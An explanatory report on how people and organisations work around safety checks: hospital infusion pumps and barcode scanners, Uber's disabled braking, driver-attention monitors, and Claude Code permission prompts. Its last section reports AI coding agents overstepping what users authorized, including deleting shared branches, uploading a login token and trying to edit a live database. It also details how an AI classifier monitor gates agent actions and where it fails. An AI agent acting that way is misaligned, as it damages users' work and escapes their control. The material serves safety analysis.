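*Sentinel Event Alert 63* (2021), a bulletin on pump safety, cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its library made up about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations. That figure doesn't measure how much harm results, because bypassing the library is itself a violation. But *A performance improvement plan to increase nurse adherence* (Gavriloff, 2011) describes a hospital that investigated a medication error and found that nurses' workarounds of the pump software had contributed to it.

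The usual measure of library use is compliance, the share of infusions that nurses run within the library. *Intravenous Smart Pump Drug Library Compliance* (2018) analyzed a year of data from 44 American hospitals in seven systems. Three of the systems had significantly higher compliance than a fourth system. Compliance also varied with the type of pump and was higher in hospitals whose libraries had more profiles.

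These results suggest that equipment matters as well as diligence. A library with a profile for each kind of ward is more likely to have limits that suit the patient, so nurses have less reason to avoid it. But the study found only correlations. Hospitals that write more profiles may also train their nurses better, and hospitals in the same system may share managers as well as a make of pump.

### Repairing the library

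In 2019, nurses at an American children's hospital were using the pumps' drug library for only 46% of infusions. *Optimizing the Use of Dose Error Reduction Software on Intravenous Infusion Pumps* (Hughes, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital raised this to 78% over 25 months, above its goal of 75%, by updating the library, training staff and reporting each unit's compliance. Hughes and colleagues attribute the largest rise in compliance and the largest fall in alerts to updating the library.

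Alerts fell from 15.9 per 100 infusions to 6.4 after the first round of changes, and eventually to 3.9. They fell even though nurses were running more infusions through the library, which should have produced more alerts. If the hospital counted alerts against all its infusions, the rate for infusions run through the library fell from about 35 per 100 (15.9 / 0.46) to 5 per 100 (3.9 / 0.78), so nurses using the library were interrupted about a seventh as often per infusion.

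This is what we would expect if irrelevant alerts had been discouraging nurses from using the library. But a hospital could also get fewer alerts and higher compliance by setting the limits so wide that almost no dose triggered an alert. To rule this out, someone would have to check whether the updated library still flagged dangerous doses.

An academic medical center in a large city started with higher compliance and gained less. *Pharmacy-driven performance improvement initiative to increase compliance* (Abboudi, Baron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of infusions run within the library rose from 77% to 83% in about two years, well short of the 95% goal. That added about 109,000 infusions a year within the library, but the same figures imply that nurses were still running about 300,000 a year outside it.

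The most helpful change was a tool for reporting problems with the library. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson watched rarely reported obstacles, partly because they lacked time. This tool opened from the patient's medication record, where nurses were already working, and their reports let a pharmacist correct the library for everyone.

A corrected library also has to reach the pumps. *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates*, a survey of five health systems in Indianapolis, found that only 18% of respondents knew that a pump in use might not have the latest version. Updates involved two steps, and staff could not easily see which version a pump had. A nurse who had reported a missing drug might look for it on an outdated pump and conclude that nobody had acted on the report.

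### Programming the pump from the order

Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest, went further and removed most of the typing by connecting its pumps to its electronic patient records (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023). The nurse scans a barcode, and the record system sends the pump the doctor's order, which a pharmacist has already approved. The nurse reviews the settings on the pump's screen and accepts them. The pump later sends data on what it delivered back to the record system, so the nurse has less to record.

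Earlier studies that Giuliano and colleagues cite found that this reduces keystrokes by about 86%. At Parkview, manual overrides fell from 2.6% before the program to 0.36% by October 2022. Edits to the pump's settings fell from 1.27 to 0.18 per 100 programmed infusions.

With this design, using the safeguard is less work than avoiding it, which was rarely true of the London scanners. But the connection can fail. When Parkview first switched it on, server problems kept orders from reaching the pumps, so the hospitals had to introduce it one department at a time. Later, nurses reported that the infusion rate had stopped appearing on the pumps. The hospitals initially ruled out recent software upgrades as the cause. Then pump records showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months, and the upgrades turned out to be responsible.

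Overrides and programming outside the library also rose during the pandemic, when temporary nurses arrived and doctors ordered new drugs that weren't in the library yet. About 75% of pumps usually had a new library within 72 hours, but staff still had to search storage rooms and ambulances for the rest. One report from late 2022 lists two pumps with a library more than a year old.

Parkview's results also depended on staffing and training. A nurse worked full time on the system, managers retrained staff who repeatedly avoided the library, and every pump had a code that opened training videos. The hospitals don't use the connection in emergencies or during anesthesia. The manufacturer of most of the pumps paid for part of the research, so other hospitals should be cautious about expecting the same results.

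### Projects without a comparison group

Apart from the London feedback trial, most of these projects compared the same hospital before and after it made changes. They show that use of the safeguard rose and that a hospital can make such changes without halting work on its wards, but they are much weaker evidence of which change caused the rise.

The project at the children's hospital is among the more convincing because it tracked compliance every week for years. Average compliance rose in five steps over eight rounds of changes, which is hard to attribute to one outside event.

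*Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) reports the share of nurses at an American burn unit who scanned at least 95% of the time. In the first three months of 2024, the share was 58%, 33% and 50%. From April the unit held short training talks, posted each nurse's scanning rate publicly, and introduced smartphones that could scan. The share was 52% in April and 48% in May, then rose to about 67% over the summer and 83% in September.

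Either the smartphones or the public posting may account for the whole increase. The unit was chosen for its low rates, and unusually low rates often rise without any intervention. Public posting may also tempt nurses to scan copied wristbands.

Hospitals are also more likely to write up a project that worked than one that failed, so published gains probably overstate what a typical hospital would get from copying the method.

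These results don't show that repairs work better than persuasion. Compliance rose by 32 points at the children's hospital and scanning by 23 points on the London wards, but the safeguards and starting points were different, and the children's hospital used persuasion as well. The academic center concentrated on repairs and gained only six points. A better argument for repairs is that a corrected dose limit helps every nurse who uses the pump afterward, while somebody has to deliver feedback every week.

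The largest gap in the evidence is that these projects measured use of the safeguard more often than harm to patients. Giuliano and colleagues cite several studies in which smart pumps that nurses programmed by hand did not measurably reduce injuries from drugs, so raising compliance with such a pump from 46% to 78% may or may not prevent injuries. Mahmoud and colleagues planned to collect better evidence on scanners by observing 1,200 doses at each of three British trusts. Observers would record whether the nurse scanned each dose, and any alert, workaround or error.

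### The 95% target

Several of these projects share a target of 95%. It was the London researchers' ultimate aim and the academic center's goal, and ISMP recommends it for pump libraries. The most influential 95% target for barcode scanning in American hospitals is the Leapfrog Group's standard, which covers scanning both the patient and the drug.

The share of graded hospitals meeting that standard rose from 47% in 2018 to 93% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). A public grade gives managers a reason to buy scanners and extend them to more wards, so Leapfrog's grading probably contributed to the rise. But there is no comparison group here either, and hospitals might have expanded scanning anyway. Leapfrog also stopped grading 450 hospitals in spring 2026 because they had not taken part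 in its recent surveys. If the 93% figure excludes them, it could overstate national progress, since hospitals with poor results have less reason to take part.

In the documents that the Leapfrog Group (2026) asks hospitals to keep, the scanning rate includes only drugs with a barcode. By that measure, the second ward of the Norwegian hospital described earlier would meet the drug half of the standard, even though 30% of all drugs there went unscanned. A hospital gets no credit for labelling more drugs, and its rate could fall if nurses didn't scan the newly labelled ones.

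A ward can also have a high average scanning rate while missing the doses that matter most. On the acute ward in the 16-month London study, nurses were much more likely to scan tablets than liquids. If injections make up 5% of a ward's doses, the ward could reach a 95% scanning rate without scanning any of them.

Finally, some scans count towards the target but protect nobody, such as scans of copied wristbands or of drugs the patient has already swallowed. Suppose nurses properly scan 850 of every 1,000 doses, and a manager demands 95%. If they produce the 100 extra scans they need in these ways, the ward meets the target but patients are no better protected than before.

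Leapfrog tries to prevent this by requiring six of eight measures against workarounds. The scoring rules that the Leapfrog Group (2026) publishes list them:

- a committee that reviews scanning data
- spare equipment
- a help desk for urgent problems
- observation of staff as they use the system
- involvement of each unit's nursing leaders
- a project to improve scanning
- evidence that the project worked
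- telling staff when the hospital has fixed a problem that may have led to workarounds

Several of these address causes that researchers have found repeatedly, such as flat batteries and complaints that nobody acts on. But a hospital that reaches 95% on every unit automatically gets credit for the improvement project and its evaluation. It then needs only four of the other six, so it can qualify with a committee, spare scanners, a help desk and meetings with nursing leaders, without observing staff as they give drugs.

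Yet observation is the measure most likely to expose a copied wristband. Leapfrog could close this gap by requiring observation at all hospitals, including those that report 95%.

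## Automated cars: safeguards switched off by drivers and by a company

Hospitals wanted nurses to use the scanner, but Uber itself disabled a safeguard on a self-driving car it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The company had switched off the emergency braking that came with the car, so preventing a collision depended heavily on one employee in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down as the car approached a pedestrian.

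### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

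| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The test driver looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The test driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
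| 0.02 | The test driver starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its test drivers to watch for them. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

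### Why the car did not brake

The Volvo came with a system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond, but it shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. They also said that the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent a command.

Uber's software could brake too, but only within limits meant to keep the ride smooth. It could not brake harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber was worried about false alarms, the same problem that led doctors to dismiss prescribing alerts, because braking hard for a nonexistent hazard is dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the test driver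 time to take over, but the software did not alert her to the emergency until the second was over.

After the delay, the software braked if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding the braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices mattered. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was traveling at about 19.3 m/s (43 mph) and was about 22 m from the point of impact. For a car that starts at speed *u* and brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*,

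speed at impact = √(*u*² − 2*ad*)

Braking at 7 m/s² for the whole 22 m would have cut the speed at impact to about 18 mph. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and would have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit.

The disabled Volvo system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

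The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver can be reasonable in experimental software, which will make mistakes. But it objected that Uber had removed one protection without making sure others could replace it.

Uber later showed that the technical conflicts could be solved. By the time it resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, so the Volvo braking could stay on. It had also stopped suppressing emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms. The lower test speed weakens this evidence, because Uber was by then driving at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

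### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars.

The tablet made the recording easier. But the NTSB pointed out that the remaining driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and that the second person had helped watch the road and, by being there, reminded the driver to pay attention. The driver probably would not have streamed a show with a colleague in the next seat.

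She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. Normalization of deviance usually starts with lapses like this that have no consequences.

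The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. People get worse at monitoring a system as it becomes more reliable, because they have fewer failures to catch.

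That description is a little generous, since she set up the phone before the trip began and Uber banned phone use. But other drivers broke the rule too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 test drivers using phones, and it fired nine and retrained nine. The true number was probably higher, because managers seldom watched video from the driver-facing cameras, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

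The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of test drivers and a failure to guard against their complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. It followed its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test the driver even after the crash.

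Uber was the operator, which in this reference means the organization that deploys an automated system and configures it. A nurse who skips a scan removes one check for one dose, whereas Uber's settings disabled Volvo's automatic braking in every test car whenever Uber's software was driving, without any decision by the person in the car. Each of Uber's decisions also relied on the test driver to compensate. Engineers delayed the software's braking because they expected her to intervene, but managers removed her colleague from the car and rarely checked whether she was watching the road.

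### How a car checks that the driver is watching

Ordinary drivers can now buy a milder form of the same arrangement, called partial automation. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise steer and control the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

The car can't measure the driver's attention directly, so it relies on indirect signs. Some cars have sensors that detect a touch on the steering wheel or a slight turning force. Others use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. If the sign is missing for too long, the car reminds the driver to pay attention.

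*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how Autopilot's reminders escalated in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car first showed a gray icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red and the car added one beep, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In the terms used for hospital software, the reminders were soft stops and the lockout was close to a hard stop.

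Companies have sold products designed to defeat these checks. In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered one company to stop selling a product it marketed as a "nag reduction device" for Teslas. NHTSA (2018) treated the product as motor vehicle equipment, which brought it under the agency's authority, and said it could endanger both customers and other road users. The company had ten days to certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution.

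An order like this can remove a product from the market, but it doesn't stop drivers from satisfying the check without buying anything or paying attention.

### What drivers learned from the reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American car insurers fund, did an early study of drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. Within a month, the drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged (*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*).

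IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two later studies, both with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often when Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation system, was on. Volvo changed the software twice during the study, and one of the changes updated the attention reminders. Distraction grew over the month in the two groups that drove before the reminder update, but not in the group that drove after it. The researchers could not attribute this difference to the update, partly because they had recruited only frequent highway drivers for the last group. Drivers in that group were still distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

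The other study, by Mueller and colleagues, followed 14 people through a month with a Tesla. None had used partial automation before. They drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Those drivers were learning, like doctors who get allergy alerts, that warnings often appeared when nothing was wrong.

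Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to the louder warnings fell by 64%. The video showed that around the warnings drivers were looking away from the road, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, and how to respond quickly when it did. Escalations alone would therefore have given the false impression that drivers were becoming much more cooperative.

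Nudging the wheel was like using a copied hospital wristband, which produces a valid scan without confirming who is in the bed. The nudge counted as a valid response, but the driver might go straight back to a phone. It still had some value because it interrupted the distraction, and longer lapses are more dangerous than short ones. IIHS says the overall effect on safety is hard to measure.

The sample was also small, and 12 of the 14 drivers were men. Only 72 warnings escalated, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in escalations may depend heavily on a few people. The Tesla results are now mainly of historical interest, because Autopilot at the time relied only on the steering wheel sensor, not the camera facing the driver.

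IIHS also rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems in March 2024. According to Fortune (2024), IIHS rated 11 systems poor and two marginal, and only Lexus's Teammate did better.

### The Tesla recall

Crash records suggest that drivers could pass the attention check without being ready to take over. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside many, for example because another driver was at fault. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in these crashes.

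For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. NHTSA also checked drivers' responses in 135 incidents and found that in 82%, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers were meeting Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged when they crashed.

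NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with software that drivers could use in too many situations. It also criticized how the car responded when drivers tried to adjust its course by hand: the wheel resisted, and then the automatic steering switched off. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design may have discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving they were supposed to supervise.

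These figures can't show how often Autopilot drivers were inattentive, because an attentive driver who brakes in time never appears in a crash file. They also don't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, so nobody knew the true crash rate.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to update their software. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. The update enlarged the alerts on some models and tightened the attention checks just after a driver switched on Autopilot and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. It also introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, and an option to switch on Autopilot with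 one pull of a lever instead of two, meant to reduce confusion about whether the car was steering.

NHTSA doubted the remedy within months. In April 2024, after learning of 20 crashes in updated cars, it opened an inquiry (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The next month it told Tesla in a letter that, with the cabin camera obscured, its test center had found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update (NHTSA, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). It also objected that the single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and that drivers could turn it on or off at will, even while driving.

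Even a better system would have some crashes, so twenty crashes do not prove that the recall failed. To judge whether it did, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for those figures.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but like a barcode scanning rate, it does not measure whether the safeguard works.

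### Attention monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Carmakers increasingly use cameras, which can detect a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone. Hands-free systems like BlueCruise need a camera because they can't require a hand on the wheel. But two crashes that the NTSB examined in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) show that camera-based monitoring can fail too.

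In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise ran into stationary cars at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked, and three people died. The NTSB found that Ford's driver monitoring missed glances away from the road and "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement" (quoted in Collision Repair Mag).

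The board also criticized Ford for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Six years after Tempe, customers could disable the kind of safeguard that Uber had disabled. Ford replied that investigators had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise. According to Reuters reporter David Shepardson, Ford also noted that one of the drivers was drunk and said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

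Two crashes can show how monitoring fails, but not how often. The drunk driver's impairment is also hard for any attention check to detect, because someone can look straight at the road and still be unable to react. But monitoring still has to work for the drivers least able to supervise the car.

The NTSB found US federal oversight of partial automation insufficient and called for stronger performance standards, better detection of distraction and mandatory recording of crash data. The board can only recommend these changes. NHTSA, which can order recalls, said in response that it had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

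The regulator was also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires an attentive driver. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars in October 2025 over traffic violations and crashes. In March 2026 the agency escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, because the system might miss problems or fail to warn drivers when visibility is poor.

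In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocked the camera or when drivers wore sunglasses or hats. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos don't establish how common this is, and some could be staged. But if even a few are genuine, current monitoring can miss a driver who is asleep.

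### When the driver shares the risk

A nurse who works around a scanner endangers a patient. The managers who disabled the Volvo's braking were not in the car, and the test driver was unhurt. A driver who cheats an attention check could die in the resulting crash. The volunteers in the IIHS studies let their attention slip while being filmed, even though they had more reason to be careful than the nurses or managers because their own lives were at risk.

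One explanation is that drivers underestimate the danger, so the risk to their own lives does little to deter them. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers thought doing other things behind the wheel was safer with partial automation on than off. Experience seldom corrects that belief, because almost every glance at a phone ends without a crash, just as almost every skipped barcode scan ends without an injury.

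Drivers also bear only part of the risk. CNN (2026) reports that in one of the Ford crashes the drivers of two stationary cars died, while the Mustang's driver had minor injuries. One of the crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. An attention check also protects people who never agreed to the risk and cannot know that the driver has stopped watching. If it protected only the driver, there would be a good argument for letting drivers switch it off, since people are usually free to risk their own lives.

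Nurses and drivers also have different motives. Nurses often skip a step to get a drug to a patient sooner, and sometimes the workaround is safer. A driver who defeats an attention check mostly gains convenience, although attentive drivers in the Tesla study had a legitimate complaint about the many false reminders.

Nobody supervises a private driver the way a ward manager supervises a nurse, so the carmaker is usually the only organization that can notice misuse and respond to it. But the driver is also the carmaker's customer, which gives the company a reason to keep reminders mild and make safeguards optional, as Tesla did with the single-pull setting and Ford did with emergency braking. Optional safeguards are a poor defense against misuse because the drivers most likely to turn them off include those who rely too much on the automation.

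## Claude Code, 2026: users who stop reading permission prompts

Programmers who use AI coding agents supervise a machine much as drivers of partly automated cars do, but a coding agent can pause for approval before it acts. A coding agent is an AI program that works on software largely by itself, reading and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one of these actions. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published figures suggesting that many users approve these prompts without reading them. Anthropic then gave most of the approval decisions to a second AI model.

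The prompts exist because agents sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to make changes to a live database. Anthropic blames overeager agents, which went past what the user had authorized while trying to finish the task.

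### How the agent asks and how users reduce the asking

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. When an action, such as running a command, needs approval, Claude Code shows it to the programmer and waits for them to approve or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading a file usually needs no approval.

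In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission because an action belongs to a broad type, whether or not anything about it looks dangerous, whereas a prescribing alert appears because a rule has found a possible problem. In the formula for prescribing alerts, *s* and *f* are both close to 1, so a prompt gives the user almost no information about the risk, and the share of prompts that deserve a refusal is roughly *p*, the share of all such actions that are dangerous.

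Users can reduce the number of permission prompts by writing a standing permission for a whole class of commands, clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt, or starting the session in a mode that has no prompts. Anthropic provides all three options, so they are more like the overrides built into a hospital's scanning system than like copied patient wristbands. But unlike a nurse's override, which covers one dose, a standing permission can cover every matching command for months.

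All three are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, gives these figures:

- 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode without prompts.
- 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.
- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version have written a standing permission for commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

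Many of the standing permissions are very broad. Anthropic gives a figure of 5% for those that allow any command, and another 43% for those that allow programs that can do nearly anything. If these are percentages of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote one that largely switched off the check.

Some of these users had good reasons. A programmer who runs the agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it loses little by skipping the prompts. Anthropic also offers a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, but says it takes work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, "hated babysitting approval prompts". One engineer there had started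 building a tool to approve the routine 90% of actions automatically and send the rest to a person.

### Why users refuse plans but not commands

Users who get prompts approve 97% of them. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, though the two figures may not cover the same users or period.

Like doctors' override rates, a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If 99% of commands are harmless, a user who read every one carefully would approve more than 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve them by reflex.

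Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they are willing to refuse the agent.

Several differences could explain the gap. A plan arrives once, usually when the user is still thinking about the task, while permission requests interrupt other work dozens of times a day. Users mainly need to know what they want to judge a plan, but to judge a command they have to work out what it will do, which may depend on files they haven't looked at. A rejected plan is also easy to fix, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

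This suggests that developers should have AI agents ask fewer, larger questions, at points where users have an opinion. But the contrast is weak evidence that users would catch more dangerous actions by reviewing plans. A user may reject a plan only because it is clumsy or uses the wrong tool, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. The plan may also omit the dangerous step, if the agent improvises it later when something fails.

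### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the AI model that approves or blocks actions in auto mode.

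The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

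The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier alone let through 116 dangerous commands. Requiring a tester to approve each one as well would have reduced that to 110. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 (13.6%) instead of 6, so the commands that fooled the classifier were apparently harder for people too.

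Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Alert fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

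Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have learned the habit in their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a practice environment.

The experiment's most serious weakness is that the testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. Some may also have assumed that the researchers had made it safe. People protecting their own work would probably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. But they wouldn't think they were being evaluated, and people who do are usually more careful.

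### Forty thousand plays of an approval game

People are much better at spotting threats when they expect them. In a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three.

Players caught two thirds of the threats, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, most likely because players saw threats far more often. About 34% of the commands in the game were dangerous, and players knew to look for them. The testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and had no warning. Real work is much closer to the testers' situation. The two groups also saw different commands, and the game attracted players through a forum popular with programmers, so the gap only roughly measures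 the effect of expecting danger.

Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that would delete everything on the computer. They missed 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35% of those that accessed files outside the task, such as stored passwords. The command they missed most often, in 64.7% of cases, looked routine by itself. The history just above the prompt showed what it would really do, but most players either didn't read the history or didn't understand it.

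Players who caught the threats often blocked safe commands too. In 35.2% of plays, the player caught every threat, but in only 20.8% did they also block no more than one safe command in five. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. A programmer this suspicious at work would keep stopping the agent for no reason. At the other extreme, 7% approved everything.

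Some commands had no single right answer. Players split almost evenly over one that displayed a settings file from the user's home folder. Some programmers keep passwords in that file and others don't, so the same command can be harmless on one computer and leak passwords on another. The computer's owner knows what is in the file, but a classifier may not have that information.

### Replacing the user's approval with a classifier

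Auto mode appeared as a preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving everything by hand and skipping all checks. It works in stages:

1. Claude Code lets some actions through without a check, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the changes. It also honors narrow standing permissions but sets the very broad ones aside.
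2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on each remaining action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick judgment is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

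The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision.

The second look reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, as with the stricter prescribing rule in the earlier example. In 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick judgment alone would have blocked 8.5%, or about 850. Adding the second look cut that to 0.4%, or about 40, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

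In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In this early account, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every request carefully.

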